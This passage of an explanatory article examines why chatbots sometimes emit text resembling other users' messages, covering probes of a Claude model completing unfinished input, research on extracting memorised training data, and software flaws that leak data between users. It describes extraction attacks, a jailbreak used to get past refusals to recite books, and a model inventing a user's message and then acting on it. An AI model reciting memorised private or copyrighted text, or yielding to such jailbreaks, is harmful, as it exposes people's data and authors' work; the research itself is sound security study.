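Some replies began in the middle of a word or clause. The blogger considered whether this text had leaked from the serving system's hidden template or whether the model was continuing what the user had typed.

To tell these apart, the blogger sent three hyphens followed on the next line by "layout: post". Many website files start with a block of settings like this, called front matter, which normally ends with a second row of hyphens. The blogger left that row out. Replies began with "_id:", "_title:" and "_categories:". Joined to "post", the last word of the message, these become "post_id:", "post_title:" and "post_categories:", which are plausible names for further settings.

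Fixed template text would be the same whatever the user typed, so we wouldn't expect it to complete the word "post". Replies to other inputs also depended on the user's words. Models usually completed the unfinished title "The Cartographer of" with words for something absent, such as "Vanished" or "Unwritten", but they completed "The Lighthouse Keeper of" with the names of real places on the coast.

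The model didn't complete every broken text. When the blogger sent "The quick brown fo", all 12 replies said the message seemed to be cut off. But when the fragment "The Carto" appeared as a title inside front matter, the model continued it with text such as ": The Cartographer's Confession". The blogger's explanation is that a broken sentence looks like a transmission error, while broken front matter looks like a file in progress.

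That last reply fits the explanation less well than the "post" replies do, because an exact continuation of "The Carto" would begin with "grapher". It begins with a colon instead, like the replies in the first screenshots and several replies to quite different inputs that other users posted later. Perhaps something Anthropic's software adds after each message, such as a label for the speaker, makes a colon likely. This is a guess, as outsiders can't see the exact tokens that reach the model. The test is good evidence that the reply isn't fixed template text, but the template could still affect how a reply starts.

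Nor does the test exclude every kind of leak:

- **Memorised text.** A model could complete "post" with "_title" and then recite a file from its training data. The study offers some evidence against recitation, since the title "The Cartographer's Confession" came up repeatedly but never with the same text. The blogger had no access to the training data to search it.
- **Context disclosure.** Anthropic or Amazon could have added text that the caller didn't see. Completing the user's last word doesn't show that the user's words were the only ones in the context window.
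- **A cross-user leak.** If the software had delivered another customer's finished reply, as in OpenAI's 2023 outage, the reply would have no reason to fit the word "post". But if a fault had placed another customer's text in the window before the user's, the model could have drawn on that text and still completed the word.

Nothing in the study points to a fault of that last kind, and the recurring themes count against it. In 14 of the first 160 replies (8.75%), the first line had a word like "cartographer" or "cartography". Private documents from unrelated customers would be unlikely to mention mapmaking so often, but one model sampling repeatedly from the same probabilities could.

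In one of the study's runs, the model also invented a user. It wrote a message from someone learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother, breaking off at "Am I". In a visible passage of reasoning, it then treated this message as the user's, guessed that the person had been about to ask "Am I being ridiculous?", and gave advice about the dough. Someone who saw only the invented message could well think it came from another customer's chat.

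### The effect of a system prompt

Unlike most products, the bare API calls sent no system prompt. On Anthropic's API, three hyphens without a system prompt produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 runs. Adding "You are a helpful assistant." made little difference (9 of 12 runs). With a longer line telling Claude that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, the model produced no documents in 24 runs and asked for clarification every time.

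This supports the idea that the model had been treating the input as part of a document. The line about messaging doesn't mention hyphens or empty messages, and only makes clear that a person is there to ask. None of the 24 runs produced a document, but the true rate could still be as high as about 12% at 95% confidence.

Letting the model write out its reasoning first had no effect by itself; the model still wrote documents in 10 of 12 runs. Combined with the short system prompt, reasoning first reduced the number of runs with documents from 9 to 1 out of 12. The blogger suggests that reasoning helps only once something in the context implies a conversation.

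Users report triggering the behaviour on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, with messages that announced further text and then stopped. This contradicts the blogger's assurance that ordinary chatbots were safe from the problem. The 0 of 24 result applies only to three bare hyphens with one system prompt, and a message that announces more text may be harder for the model to recognise as incomplete.

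### Replications and limits

One of these messages spread on X before users discussed it in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong. The version in the thread was "see the below" with a dash on the next line. The person who started the thread first thought Claude had displayed other users' prompts, then decided it was completing an unfinished message. Asking for "the math proof below" or "the story below" produced a proof or a story. This fits the second explanation, because a stranger's leaked text would not change to match the request.

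When users asked Claude why it had written such a reply, its answers firmly attributed the text to their own prompt. This supports the completion theory, as the thread's author thought, but only weakly, because the model has no record of how it produced the text and can only interpret the conversation.

Others in the thread had mixed results:

- One reader reproduced the behaviour about 70% of the time on Opus 5.
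- Another failed in more than 30 attempts on claude.ai with memory switched off, but succeeded through the API with both Opus 5 and Fable, another Claude model.
- A third found that it worked almost every time on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, when reasoning was off.
- Someone who compared accounts on the same subscription tier concluded that some could not show the behaviour at all, possibly because Anthropic routed their requests differently.

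The behaviour itself is therefore well established, since unconnected people produced it through several services. Nobody in the thread repeated the blogger's measurements.

Many of the posted replies looked like private conversations. One had 28 numbered turns between an assistant and a user who was unsure about a therapist's advice. Others featured people in a manic state or attempts to talk Claude out of its rules. One commenter inferred that the model was drawing on its safety post-training. Another replied that people post alarming outputs more often than ordinary ones such as recipes. The first commenter conceded that asking for "the transcript below" might have skewed the results.

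Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student in social psychology, generated several hundred replies and discussed them in the essay *What Claude saw below*. Nicholls calls a leak of other users' data "vanishingly unlikely" but admits to having no proof against it. Nicholls doubts a leak partly because the supposed users wrote in Claude's own style, with favourite words such as "genuinely" and "load-bearing", and partly because many replies drew on Nicholls's saved memory, which a later section examines.

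The style argument is evidence against the text being a real customer's prompt, though one reader in the LessWrong thread found the text much more human than Claude's usual writing. The argument is weaker evidence against memorisation. Magpie shows that developers can have a model write both the user and assistant turns of conversations used to train its successors, and a passage memorised from such data would also sound like a model.

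A single reply can be hard to classify. For example, a reader's comment under the LessWrong version of the essay *What Claude Saw Below* includes a line about sticking to HTML because other formats "dont show on mobile", inside a tag labelled as user preferences. The line could be the reader's own setting, somebody else's, or an invention in the format the software uses for such settings. The reader doesn't say whether they had ever written it.

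The blogger's study has its own weaknesses. One person did it in a day, and Opus 5, the model under investigation, ran the probes and drafted the analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the findings and recalculated the statistics, which led the blogger to drop two claims. A second model can catch arithmetic errors, but it can't make up for groups as small as 12 runs. After seeing that some results were unclear, the blogger also added runs to them, which makes the reported p-values less reliable.

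The data also has a gap because Anthropic's content filter stopped about 77 of the 720 calls (10.7%) on the company's API and withheld most or all of the text. Nearly all the stopped calls contained unfinished documents, the group the study set out to describe. The blogger published the scripts and every raw response, so anyone can recount the results or run the same inputs on another model.

Nicholls found the behaviour mainly in Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August. Some people in the LessWrong thread also thought Anthropic had fixed it on claude.ai. Nicholls knew of no public comment from the company, so the fix is inferred from failed attempts to trigger the behaviour. None of these accounts reports a test of a later Claude model.

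## Memorised training text

A chat model that answers a blank message with a maths question may have invented the question or repeated one from its training data. The reply looks much the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers first need to define precisely what it means for a model to have memorised a text.

### What counts as memorised

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) define extraction as a model reproducing specific training text in its output. They define memorisation more broadly, to include any text that someone could reconstruct by examining the model by any means. Extraction therefore proves memorisation, but a model can also have memorised a passage that nobody has managed to extract.

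Two further terms come from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*:

- **Extractable.** Someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce the passage.
- **Discoverable.** The model produces the passage when given the words that come just before it in the training data. The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it writes the other 50.

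If a user asked for message -3 and the model returned a memorised letter, that would be extraction without the user supplying the letter's first lines.

Both definitions depend on what counts as a match. A verbatim match must be exact, while a near-verbatim match allows a few changes, and choosing one over the other can reverse the result. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 2 models on novels including *The Great Gatsby*. For one passage, the measured probability of the exact wording was zero, but the probability of a version within five edits was 86%. A single version, one edit away from the original, accounted for 63%.

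The traditional test also gives only a yes or a no. The model picks the most probable token at every step, and the researchers check the result once. If the correct token comes second at a single step, the passage counts as not memorised, even though a user who requested several replies might well see it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore asks how often a passage appears over many samples. If one reply reproduces it with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replies is

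1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A passage is "(n, p)-discoverably extractable" if the chance that a model produces it at least once in n attempts is at least p. Cooper and colleagues found a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* that one Llama model completed with a probability of about 35%, so two attempts give a better than even chance of seeing it. At a probability of 0.1%, the same chance would take 693 attempts. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, uses the same definition to describe what a regular user could extract with a given number of queries.

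### Facts and stock phrases

A model can know a fact without having memorised any sentence that states it. It can write that the BBC has its headquarters in London in dozens of ways, and some of them will match a web page by chance. Researchers therefore count only long matches as memorised text. Nasr and colleagues looked at news articles that postdated the largest training datasets and, apart from direct quotations, found no chance overlap longer than 25 tokens. They set their minimum match length at twice that, 50 tokens, and excluded strings with little variety, such as lists of numbers.

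Even a long match can be misleading about its source when the text is widely reproduced. Copyright notices, software licences and alphabetical lists of countries appear on so many pages that a model may well have memorised them, but nobody can tell which page they came from. Cooper and colleagues found an example with Phi 4, a model that Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. It completed passages from four small areas of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by the journalist Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations that the book reprints, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, so Phi 4 almost certainly memorised them from other sources.

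The same caution applies to an invented message -3. If it contains a sentence such as "Please find attached the minutes of our last meeting", finding the same sentence in a real email is not evidence that the model has seen that email.

### What makes memorisation more likely

Models are much more likely to reproduce a text that occurs many times in their training data. Training repeatedly on the same data has a similar effect, which Nasr and colleagues confirmed by comparing models that had made different numbers of passes through their data. When the training data are secret, a text's popularity is a rough guide to how often it was repeated. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared 81 books and found that those with more reader ratings on Goodreads tended to be better memorised (rank correlation 0.70).

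Removing duplicate documents from the training data may do little to reduce memorisation. The Pythia research models come in versions trained with and without duplicates. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, Nasr and colleagues estimated that removing duplicates reduced the number of extractable passages by only about 5%. Copied text made up slightly more of the deduplicated model's output, at 0.58% of tokens compared with 0.45%. They think the removal was too coarse because it left passages that recur inside otherwise different documents.

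Larger models generally memorise more. In the same study, copied text made up 0.79% of the tokens produced by the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model, against 0.29% for the 7-billion version. This pattern doesn't hold for every text. Cooper and colleagues found that, at their strictest setting, Pythia 12B could reproduce slightly more of the novel *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B, though both could reproduce well under 1% of it.

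Prompt length also matters, because each additional correct word makes the right continuation more probable. Cooper and colleagues tried openings of between 25 and 800 tokens and extracted more text with longer ones. But the gains levelled off, and they could not extract some passages of Coates's book from Llama 3.1 70B at any of these lengths.

Three hyphens or an empty message give the model no such opening, so it is less likely to recite a particular letter than if the user had pasted in the letter's first half, but recitation is still possible.

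### Strange prompts can release real text

A peculiar reply to a peculiar prompt can still be memorised training text, as Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, which at first seemed to have memorised almost nothing. When they gave it random scraps of web text to continue, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to copied runs of 50 or more tokens.

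They then found a repetitive kind of prompt that the model followed for a while before producing unrelated text. Much of that text was nonsense, but copied passages were about 150 times as common as before. With $200 worth of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training data. The longest, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters. Others included whole poems, the abstract of a scientific paper and an email signature with a person's contact details.

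The researchers searched 15,000 of the model's outputs for personal details such as names, phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, and found memorised personal data in 16.9% of them. These outputs came from a deliberate attack, and the rate in ordinary conversations would be far lower.

OpenAI has not published its training data, so the study counted a passage as memorised only if it matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text. When the researchers searched for 494 outputs by hand with Google, they found 150 on the web, while the automatic method had found only 70. They found no source for the other 344. Some of those may come from pages that Google doesn't index, but many are presumably invented, so a single strange prompt can produce both memorised and invented text.

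Nasr and colleagues suspect that long repetition has the same effect as the marker that separates documents in training, so the model starts afresh. They found some support for this in Llama 7B, whose internal values for a repeated word came to resemble those for the marker. But Llama 7B did not release training data when it drifted from the repetition, so this can't be the whole explanation. The attack also failed on the other commercial models they tried, and they told OpenAI about it before publishing. The attack therefore shows that models can release training data, but not how often current models do.

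In a follow-up test, the researchers gave the model the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly in only 3.5% of cases, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sister model with less chat training, did so in 75%. A user who pastes the first half of a suspicious letter into a chatbot and gets a different ending has therefore learned very little about where the letter came from.

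### Recovering the conversations used in post-training

In the Magpie experiment, a model was given only the marker that opens a user's message and wrote the message itself. The experiment did not show whether the messages were invented or copied from post-training conversations. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) answered that question in *Extracting alignment data in open models* by using a similar procedure on models whose developers had published their training data.

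Their main test used OLMo 2 13B, an open model whose first stage of post-training included 939,000 example conversations. The researchers gave it the opening markers, sampled up to a million texts, and looked for the training example closest to each. They first compared the texts character by character and found that, by the usual standard of 90% similarity, the model had copied almost nothing.

They then compared the texts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. By this measure, many of the samples were very close to a training example. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching would have underestimated the amount of memorised text by a factor of at least ten. The average similarity to the nearest example was 0.892 with the opening markers, compared with 0.857 when the model had only the marker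 for the start of a document. Developers normally introduce the chat markers in post-training, which may be why prompting with them brings back data from that stage.

A second model, Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, had learned to solve maths problems through reinforcement learning. It reproduced some of its training questions word for word. In one case it wrote out a question about dividing polynomials, worked through it and gave the correct answer. This was a mixed output, because the question and answer were in the training data but the working was not.

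This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers, and it isn't obvious why that would teach the model the questions. They don't know why many of the questions still became more probable during training, in some cases rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

So user-like text from a blank turn can be a copy, or a near copy, of a message from post-training rather than an invention. If a developer trains on its customers' chats, that message could have come from a real customer.

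These results don't show that most such text is copied. Barbero and colleagues count a sample as memorised when its similarity score is at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by reading examples, and two differently worded versions of a standard exam question might reach it. Their method also requires control over the chat markers, which users of commercial services normally don't have. When Claude Opus 5 wrote messages in a user's voice, it may have been in a similar position to OLMo, but only Anthropic could compare those messages with the training data.

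### How much of a book a model can hold

Books make good test material because researchers can compare a model's output with the original. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that some developers have used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book in small steps. At each step, they gave the model being tested the first half of the window and calculated the probability that it would reproduce the second half exactly.

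On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. For most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text could be extracted, but the model had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost completely. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, the model could generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

Commercial models have safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to carry on, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the safeguards. The table gives the results of both studies for the first Harry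 Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | Text in 50-token passages with a probability of at least 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.3% | The same, with a probability of at least 50% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | The same, at least 1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | The same, at least 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Near-verbatim blocks of 100 words or more, in order |
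| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | The same blocks |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | The same blocks |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | The same blocks |

The first four rows can't be compared with the last four, because Cooper and colleagues supplied part of the true text for every passage, while Ahmed and colleagues supplied only the opening. The last four rows also can't be used to rank the commercial models, because each figure comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, so its 4% shows how far the method got, not how much the model had memorised. Even 4% is about 3,200 words.

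Harry Potter is also an extreme case, and most runs on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues included a novel published after the models' training had ended. None of the models could continue it, as expected if the other results came from memory.

The results show that even a very long passage can come from the weights. The longest unbroken block, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran to 9,070 words. But a user who asks for message -3 is unlikely to receive a chapter of a novel by accident, because the Claude run took 480 continuation requests, each building on the text so far.

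### Text that further training hides

Post-training can stop a model from reciting a text without removing the text from its weights. Liu and colleagues found this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning, and the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors.

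These percentages come from a less strict measure than Ahmed and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues drew 100 samples for every excerpt and counted any matching run of five words or more, after removing phrases already in the prompt. In the Murakami experiment, about three quarters of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words, which a model can sometimes produce without having memorised the page. But some results are much stronger. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words. Before fine-tuning, it had produced no run longer than 26 words from any of the 81 books.

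Llama 3.1 405B shows the effect most clearly because Meta released versions from before and after post-training. The base version reached 92% on the five-word measure. Post-training reduced the scores to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised them to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect in a related test, which suggests that fine-tuning on real novels enabled the models to reproduce text they had already memorised.

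The same study shows why a failed web search is weak evidence that a model invented a passage. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages they had extracted, and about 61% had no exact match. Many turned up once the search ignored capitals and punctuation, but roughly 13% of the passages longer than 150 words were still missing. These were real passages from published books, and 80 of the 81 books were in pirated collections that a web search wouldn't normally cover.

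*Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a model can learn to write something that training only ever penalised. The experiment used made-up passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26. A small Pythia model first saw the passwords only as examples of what not to write after the word "regular". Roger then trained it to write most of them after a different word, "reverse", and checked whether it had also become more likely to write the passwords left out of this second round of training.

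The model gave the correct tokens a probability only 13% higher than chance, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8% each. Over a whole password, this made the right answer about seven times as likely as a random guess, but still less than one chance in 10²¹. The effect also depended on an artificial setup in which half of the model's weights stayed fixed during part of the training. The experiment shows that penalised text can leave a trace in a model, but it gives no reason to expect a chatbot to recite passwords that its developer trained it to avoid.

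### Between copying and inventing

Some text, such as paraphrase, falls between copying and invention. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote about a pale shape between the trees and a doomed young knight called Ser Waymar, as the novel does, but in different words. The study's measure gave this a score of exactly zero. Under the definitions used here, it is also a fabrication because it doesn't reproduce the source's wording, although the names and plot plainly come from the book. For a novel, this is mainly a question of copyright, but a paraphrase of a private letter could reveal its contents without a single matching sentence.

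Templates with new details are harder still. One of OLMo's samples was a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. A training example had the same question, the same correct option and nearly the same explanation, but most of the wrong options were different. The two texts scored 0.986 on similarity of meaning but only 0.699 on similarity of characters. The model probably learned the question from that example or one like it, but it generated the new numbers itself.

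A model could produce a business letter in the same way, using a memorised layout with an invented name and sum of money. A search for the whole letter would find no match and a search for its standard sentences would find many, but neither result would show whether the person named in it exists. Models can also combine two sources, as ChatGPT did with the text of two well-known software licences.

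Credentials such as passwords, access keys and account numbers are a special case because their form is easy to learn but their content is supposed to be impossible to guess. A model that has seen thousands of keys can write the usual prefix followed by the right number of characters, producing a key that looks valid but doesn't work.

The data a model outputs can also be real. Nasr and colleagues recovered an exact bitcoin address from ChatGPT, along with other random identifiers. Among the outputs that contained something resembling personal data, 85.8% contained real details that the researchers could find in their web collection. They used an attack that was good at extracting memorised text, so this share can't be applied to a key that appears in an ordinary chat.

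For a random string, an exact match with a web page is very strong evidence of memorisation. A common type of identifier, the version 4 UUID, has 122 random bits, which allow about 5 × 10³⁶ possibilities, so a model that reproduces one from a web page hasn't guessed it. Without a match, the form of the string may still help a little, because some formats include a checksum, a part calculated from the rest. About one in ten random card numbers will pass the check that payment cards use, so passing it is almost no evidence of copying. For an older type of bitcoin address, the odds are about one in four billion, so an address that passes was almost certainly copied.

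A copied key may not be secret, however, because software manuals print sample keys for readers to replace with their own. A single wrong character can also make a memorised key invalid. Only the organisation that issues the keys can confirm whether a given key was ever in use.

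## Text leaked from the context window or from another user

An access key in a reply may be real even if the model never memorised it. The software may have put the key in the model's context for that reply (context disclosure), or the key may belong to another customer (a cross-user leak). Users often confuse the two.

If another user's text reaches the context window, the model can quote it as easily as it quotes the system prompt. For example, the software might fetch the wrong customer's contract and place it before the user's question. If the model then quotes the contract, this is still a cross-user leak, because the software failed to keep the two customers' files apart.

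### Example queries that looked like strangers' prompts

In June 2026, a blogger at noperator.dev asked Claude's deep research feature about the causes of the First World War. The feature uses subagents, which are separate runs of the model with their own context windows, and shows a short title for the research. This title began "Causes of WWI research" but continued into a passage about turning update warnings back on in Windows and macOS. The page cut off most of the title, and the blogger found the rest by inspecting the page's code.

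The blogger spent an hour repeating the request and got an overlong or irrelevant title about 5–10% of the time. Most of the extra text was broken fragments of HTML, but some passages were longer. One contained questions about Hebrew calligraphy lessons in Sydney, followed by an assistant's questions about the person's skill level and preferred style. Another was an instruction to write research titles of fewer than five words. A third was a request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, inside a block of data with a scenario number and timestamp.

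The blogger worried that these were other users' prompts and reported them to Anthropic. The company replied that they were not a privacy leak. It said the page was displaying a subagent's internal context, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, web search data and the user's own preferences, and that the queries were examples Anthropic had written into the system prompt to teach the model how to behave.

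Two of the passages fit this explanation well. The instruction about titles is plainly an operator's text, and a customer asking for a pelican would be unlikely to include a scenario number and a field for the expected output. The calligraphy exchange is harder to judge because a real customer could easily have asked those questions. There the explanation rests on Anthropic's statement, although Anthropic, unlike the blogger, could compare the text with its own prompt.

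Anthropic's reply doesn't explain why the same question brought up different passages, or why most runs showed none. If the passages were copies of fixed examples, some should eventually have repeated word for word, but the blogger doesn't report whether any did. The model that wrote the titles may also have kept generating after it finished a title and invented more examples in the same style, as base models do when they finish an answer and start a new instruction. Some of the passages could therefore be invented text modelled on real context.

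### True details in invented letters

The context window can also supply facts for a text that the model otherwise makes up. Luke Nicholls, the psychology student who collected several hundred strange replies from Claude, had saved memory switched on, so the software added facts from earlier chats to the context window. *What Claude Saw Below* describes how Nicholls sent Claude "see the below" and a dash. Claude first replied that nothing had arrived, but on the second attempt it produced a short biography of Nicholls's late father, who co-created the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*.

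The biography was accurate, but Nicholls remembered telling Claude only the father's name and profession. The name most likely came from saved memory and the rest from the model's weights, since the father was a published author with a public record. Someone who forgot that the name was in saved memory might conclude that Claude had read private files.

Another reply was a rejection letter from the medical journal *The Lancet Psychiatry*, addressed to "Dr. Nicholls". It had a manuscript number, a title and a detailed ethical objection to how the study had treated people at risk of psychosis. Nicholls had never conducted the study, but its subject was close to Nicholls's real research on chatbots and delusions. Anyone who checked the letter would find a real researcher, a real journal and a plausible topic, but the model had invented the letter around a few facts from its context window.

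The replies also included confessions in Nicholls's voice. One described a conversation with GPT about a paper Nicholls had really written, during which GPT suggested that Nicholls was an example of the problem the paper studied. The family history in that reply was basically true, but the conversation never happened. Nicholls's brother pointed out that the writing didn't sound like Nicholls. Nicholls suggests this is because saved memory holds summaries of past chats rather than the chats themselves, so the model had the facts but not Nicholls's phrasing.

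Nicholls argues that such specific personal details can't have come from a stranger's conversation. This is a good argument for the replies that contain such details, but it doesn't cover every reply. One reply asked Claude to make a story about a duck "more mature and dark" and to put the writer's name at the end. Nothing connects this request to Nicholls. The model may have invented it or memorised it from post-training data, and we can't tell which from the wording.

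Some replies described the context window. One listed memory files, a profile, preferences and a location as contents of the system prompt, followed by a claim that all of it was self-generated and that no user existed. The list may well be accurate, since Nicholls confirms that the software supplied saved memories, but the claim that no user existed is false.

### ChatGPT's leak in March 2023

The software around a chatbot can send one user's data to another, as ChatGPT's did in March 2023. A cancelled request could leave a user's data in a shared connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. According to OpenAI, the fault was in an open-source library that connected ChatGPT's servers to their cache.

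At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change to its servers that greatly increased the number of cancelled requests. Besides the titles of other people's chats, some users may have seen the first message of a new conversation. The fault may also have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including names, email and postal addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. OpenAI believes that very few of these people's details reached anyone else, because the recipient had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit a particular account page at the right time.

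OpenAI responded by adding a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. It also searched its logs to identify the people affected and notified them.

This is a confirmed cross-user leak, but none of the exposed text that OpenAI describes appeared in the model's replies to other customers. The titles appeared in the list of past chats, and the payment details appeared in emails and on an account page. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about strange replies. A similar fault could affect a reply if, for example, the software placed one user's saved memory in another user's context window.

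### Wrong cache entries

Security advisories from 2026 (public notices about flaws and, usually, their fixes) describe other faults that could expose one user's data to another. The advisories are not evidence that anyone's data leaked. They cover open-source software, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a large commercial service has a similar flaw.

A cache stores each item under a key, and two users who share a key can receive each other's items. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59213* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes this fault in Open WebUI, a chat interface that people run on their own servers. The software should have built a separate key for each user, but its code passed the key-building function under the wrong parameter name. All users therefore shared one entry until it expired. The entry listed the models available to a user, so the flaw didn't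 expose conversations.

A semantic cache stores whole replies and reuses one, without running the model again, when a new question is close enough in meaning to an earlier one. After one user asks for an earlier message and receives it, another user who asks for message -3 might get the same reply if the cache treats the two requests as equivalent and doesn't keep each user's replies separate.

Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs, tries to keep cached replies apart with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the system prompt. The software should reuse a reply only if the fingerprints match. Spring's *Semantic Cache Cross-Tenant Isolation Bypass via SHA-256 Truncation* (2026) reports that version 2.0.0 could share replies between unrelated contexts. As the title indicates, the software shortened the hash, which makes it more likely that two different system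 prompts get the same fingerprint. With n system prompts and a random-looking fingerprint of b bits, the chance that at least two of them match is about

1 − e^(−n²/2^(b+1))

Spring doesn't give the number of bits. If the software kept 16, for example, 300 system prompts would have about a 50% chance of at least one match. With the full 256 bits, the chance would be negligible.

Even after such a match, the cache returns the old answer only if the new question resembles the old one. A reply meant for another company's customer could therefore look like a normal answer to the recipient's question, perhaps with the wrong name or order number.

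### Misrouted responses and unfiltered searches

Software can also produce the right response and send it to the wrong person. This could happen in some systems using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI applications to tools and data. Each client (the program making the requests) numbers its messages, starting from 0, to match responses to requests. According to GCVE's *GHSA-345p-7cg4-v4c7*, if a server uses the same connection handler for several clients, messages from two clients can have the same number, and the handler may then send one client's response to the other.

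The flaw affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the official toolkit for the TypeScript programming language, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws. The flaw's severity score is 7.1 out of 10. If the misrouted response contained a file and the receiving application passed it to a model, the model could summarise a stranger's file as if it belonged to the user. Message numbers matter in this fault, but the client software assigns them, not the user.

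Retrieval can also expose one user's text to another. Many products store all their users' documents in one database and search it for passages that resemble the question. The search needs to limit the results to documents the user may read. Otherwise, the closest match could come from someone else's files. The software would then put that passage in the context window, and the model would treat it like any other retrieved document.

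INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59098* (2026) reports that a search function in LobeChat, another chat interface, did not restrict results by user. A logged-in attacker could supply the identifier of someone else's file and retrieve its text, name and metadata. OSV's *GHSA-h36f-rqpx-j5wx* (2026) describes unauthorised access to files and knowledge bases through the search that Open WebUI runs during a chat.

An ordinary LobeChat user would be unlikely to trigger this flaw by accident, because the described attack requires the identifier of another person's file. An unrestricted search across everyone's documents would be a greater risk, since an innocent question could retrieve a stranger's passage that resembled it. That passage would probably be relevant to the question. A request for message -3 would therefore be unlikely to return a completely unrelated letter this way, although a vague request can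 match almost anything.

### Memory faults

A C program that reads item -3 of a list returns whatever bytes lie before the list in memory. The software that runs a model can have similar bugs, particularly in code that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the calculation.

In January 2024, *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) gave an early demonstration that one program could recover data another program had left in a fast area of GPU memory. The attack could listen in on another user's chat with a language model, even when the two programs ran in separate containers, which are meant to isolate them. According to the disclosure by the security firm Trail of Bits (*LeftoverLocals*, 2024), the flaw affected GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination.

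The attack needs very little code, but the attacker's program must run on the same machine while the victim is using the GPU, as SecurityWeek reported, so someone who only types into a chat box can't carry it out. The attacker also reads the stolen text in a separate program, so the demonstration doesn't explain how a stranger's text could appear in an ordinary user's conversation.

NVD's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in vLLM that could return part or all of one user's result to another user. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, processes requests from several users together in a batch. One step in the calculation multiplies several numbers to find where its input begins. If the product was too large for its integer type, it wrapped round to a wrong value, and the step could then use another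 user's input. The flaw was published in August 2026, and version 0.27.0 fixed it.

If this happened, a real reply meant for someone else could appear in a chat even if nobody had tried to steal it. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) lists the flaw with a medium severity score of 5.3 and high attack complexity. Neither entry reports a customer receiving another person's text.

Other memory faults might affect a reply without putting readable text into it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026) describes a problem in how vLLM unpacks compressed model files. vLLM reserves memory for a table of weights but counts the table's entries with a 32-bit integer. A table of 65,536 by 65,536 has 4,294,967,296 entries, which becomes 0 when cut to 32 bits. vLLM would therefore fill in none of the table and leave whatever was already in that memory, possibly including data from other users' requests.

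vLLM gives no warning and carries on with the calculation. An attacker could create such a file, but someone running vLLM would have to load it. Even then, the model would use the leftover numbers as weights. That seems more likely to turn its output into nonsense than to reproduce anyone's sentences, although the advisory treats any such mixing of users' data as a breach of confidentiality.

### A disputed fault

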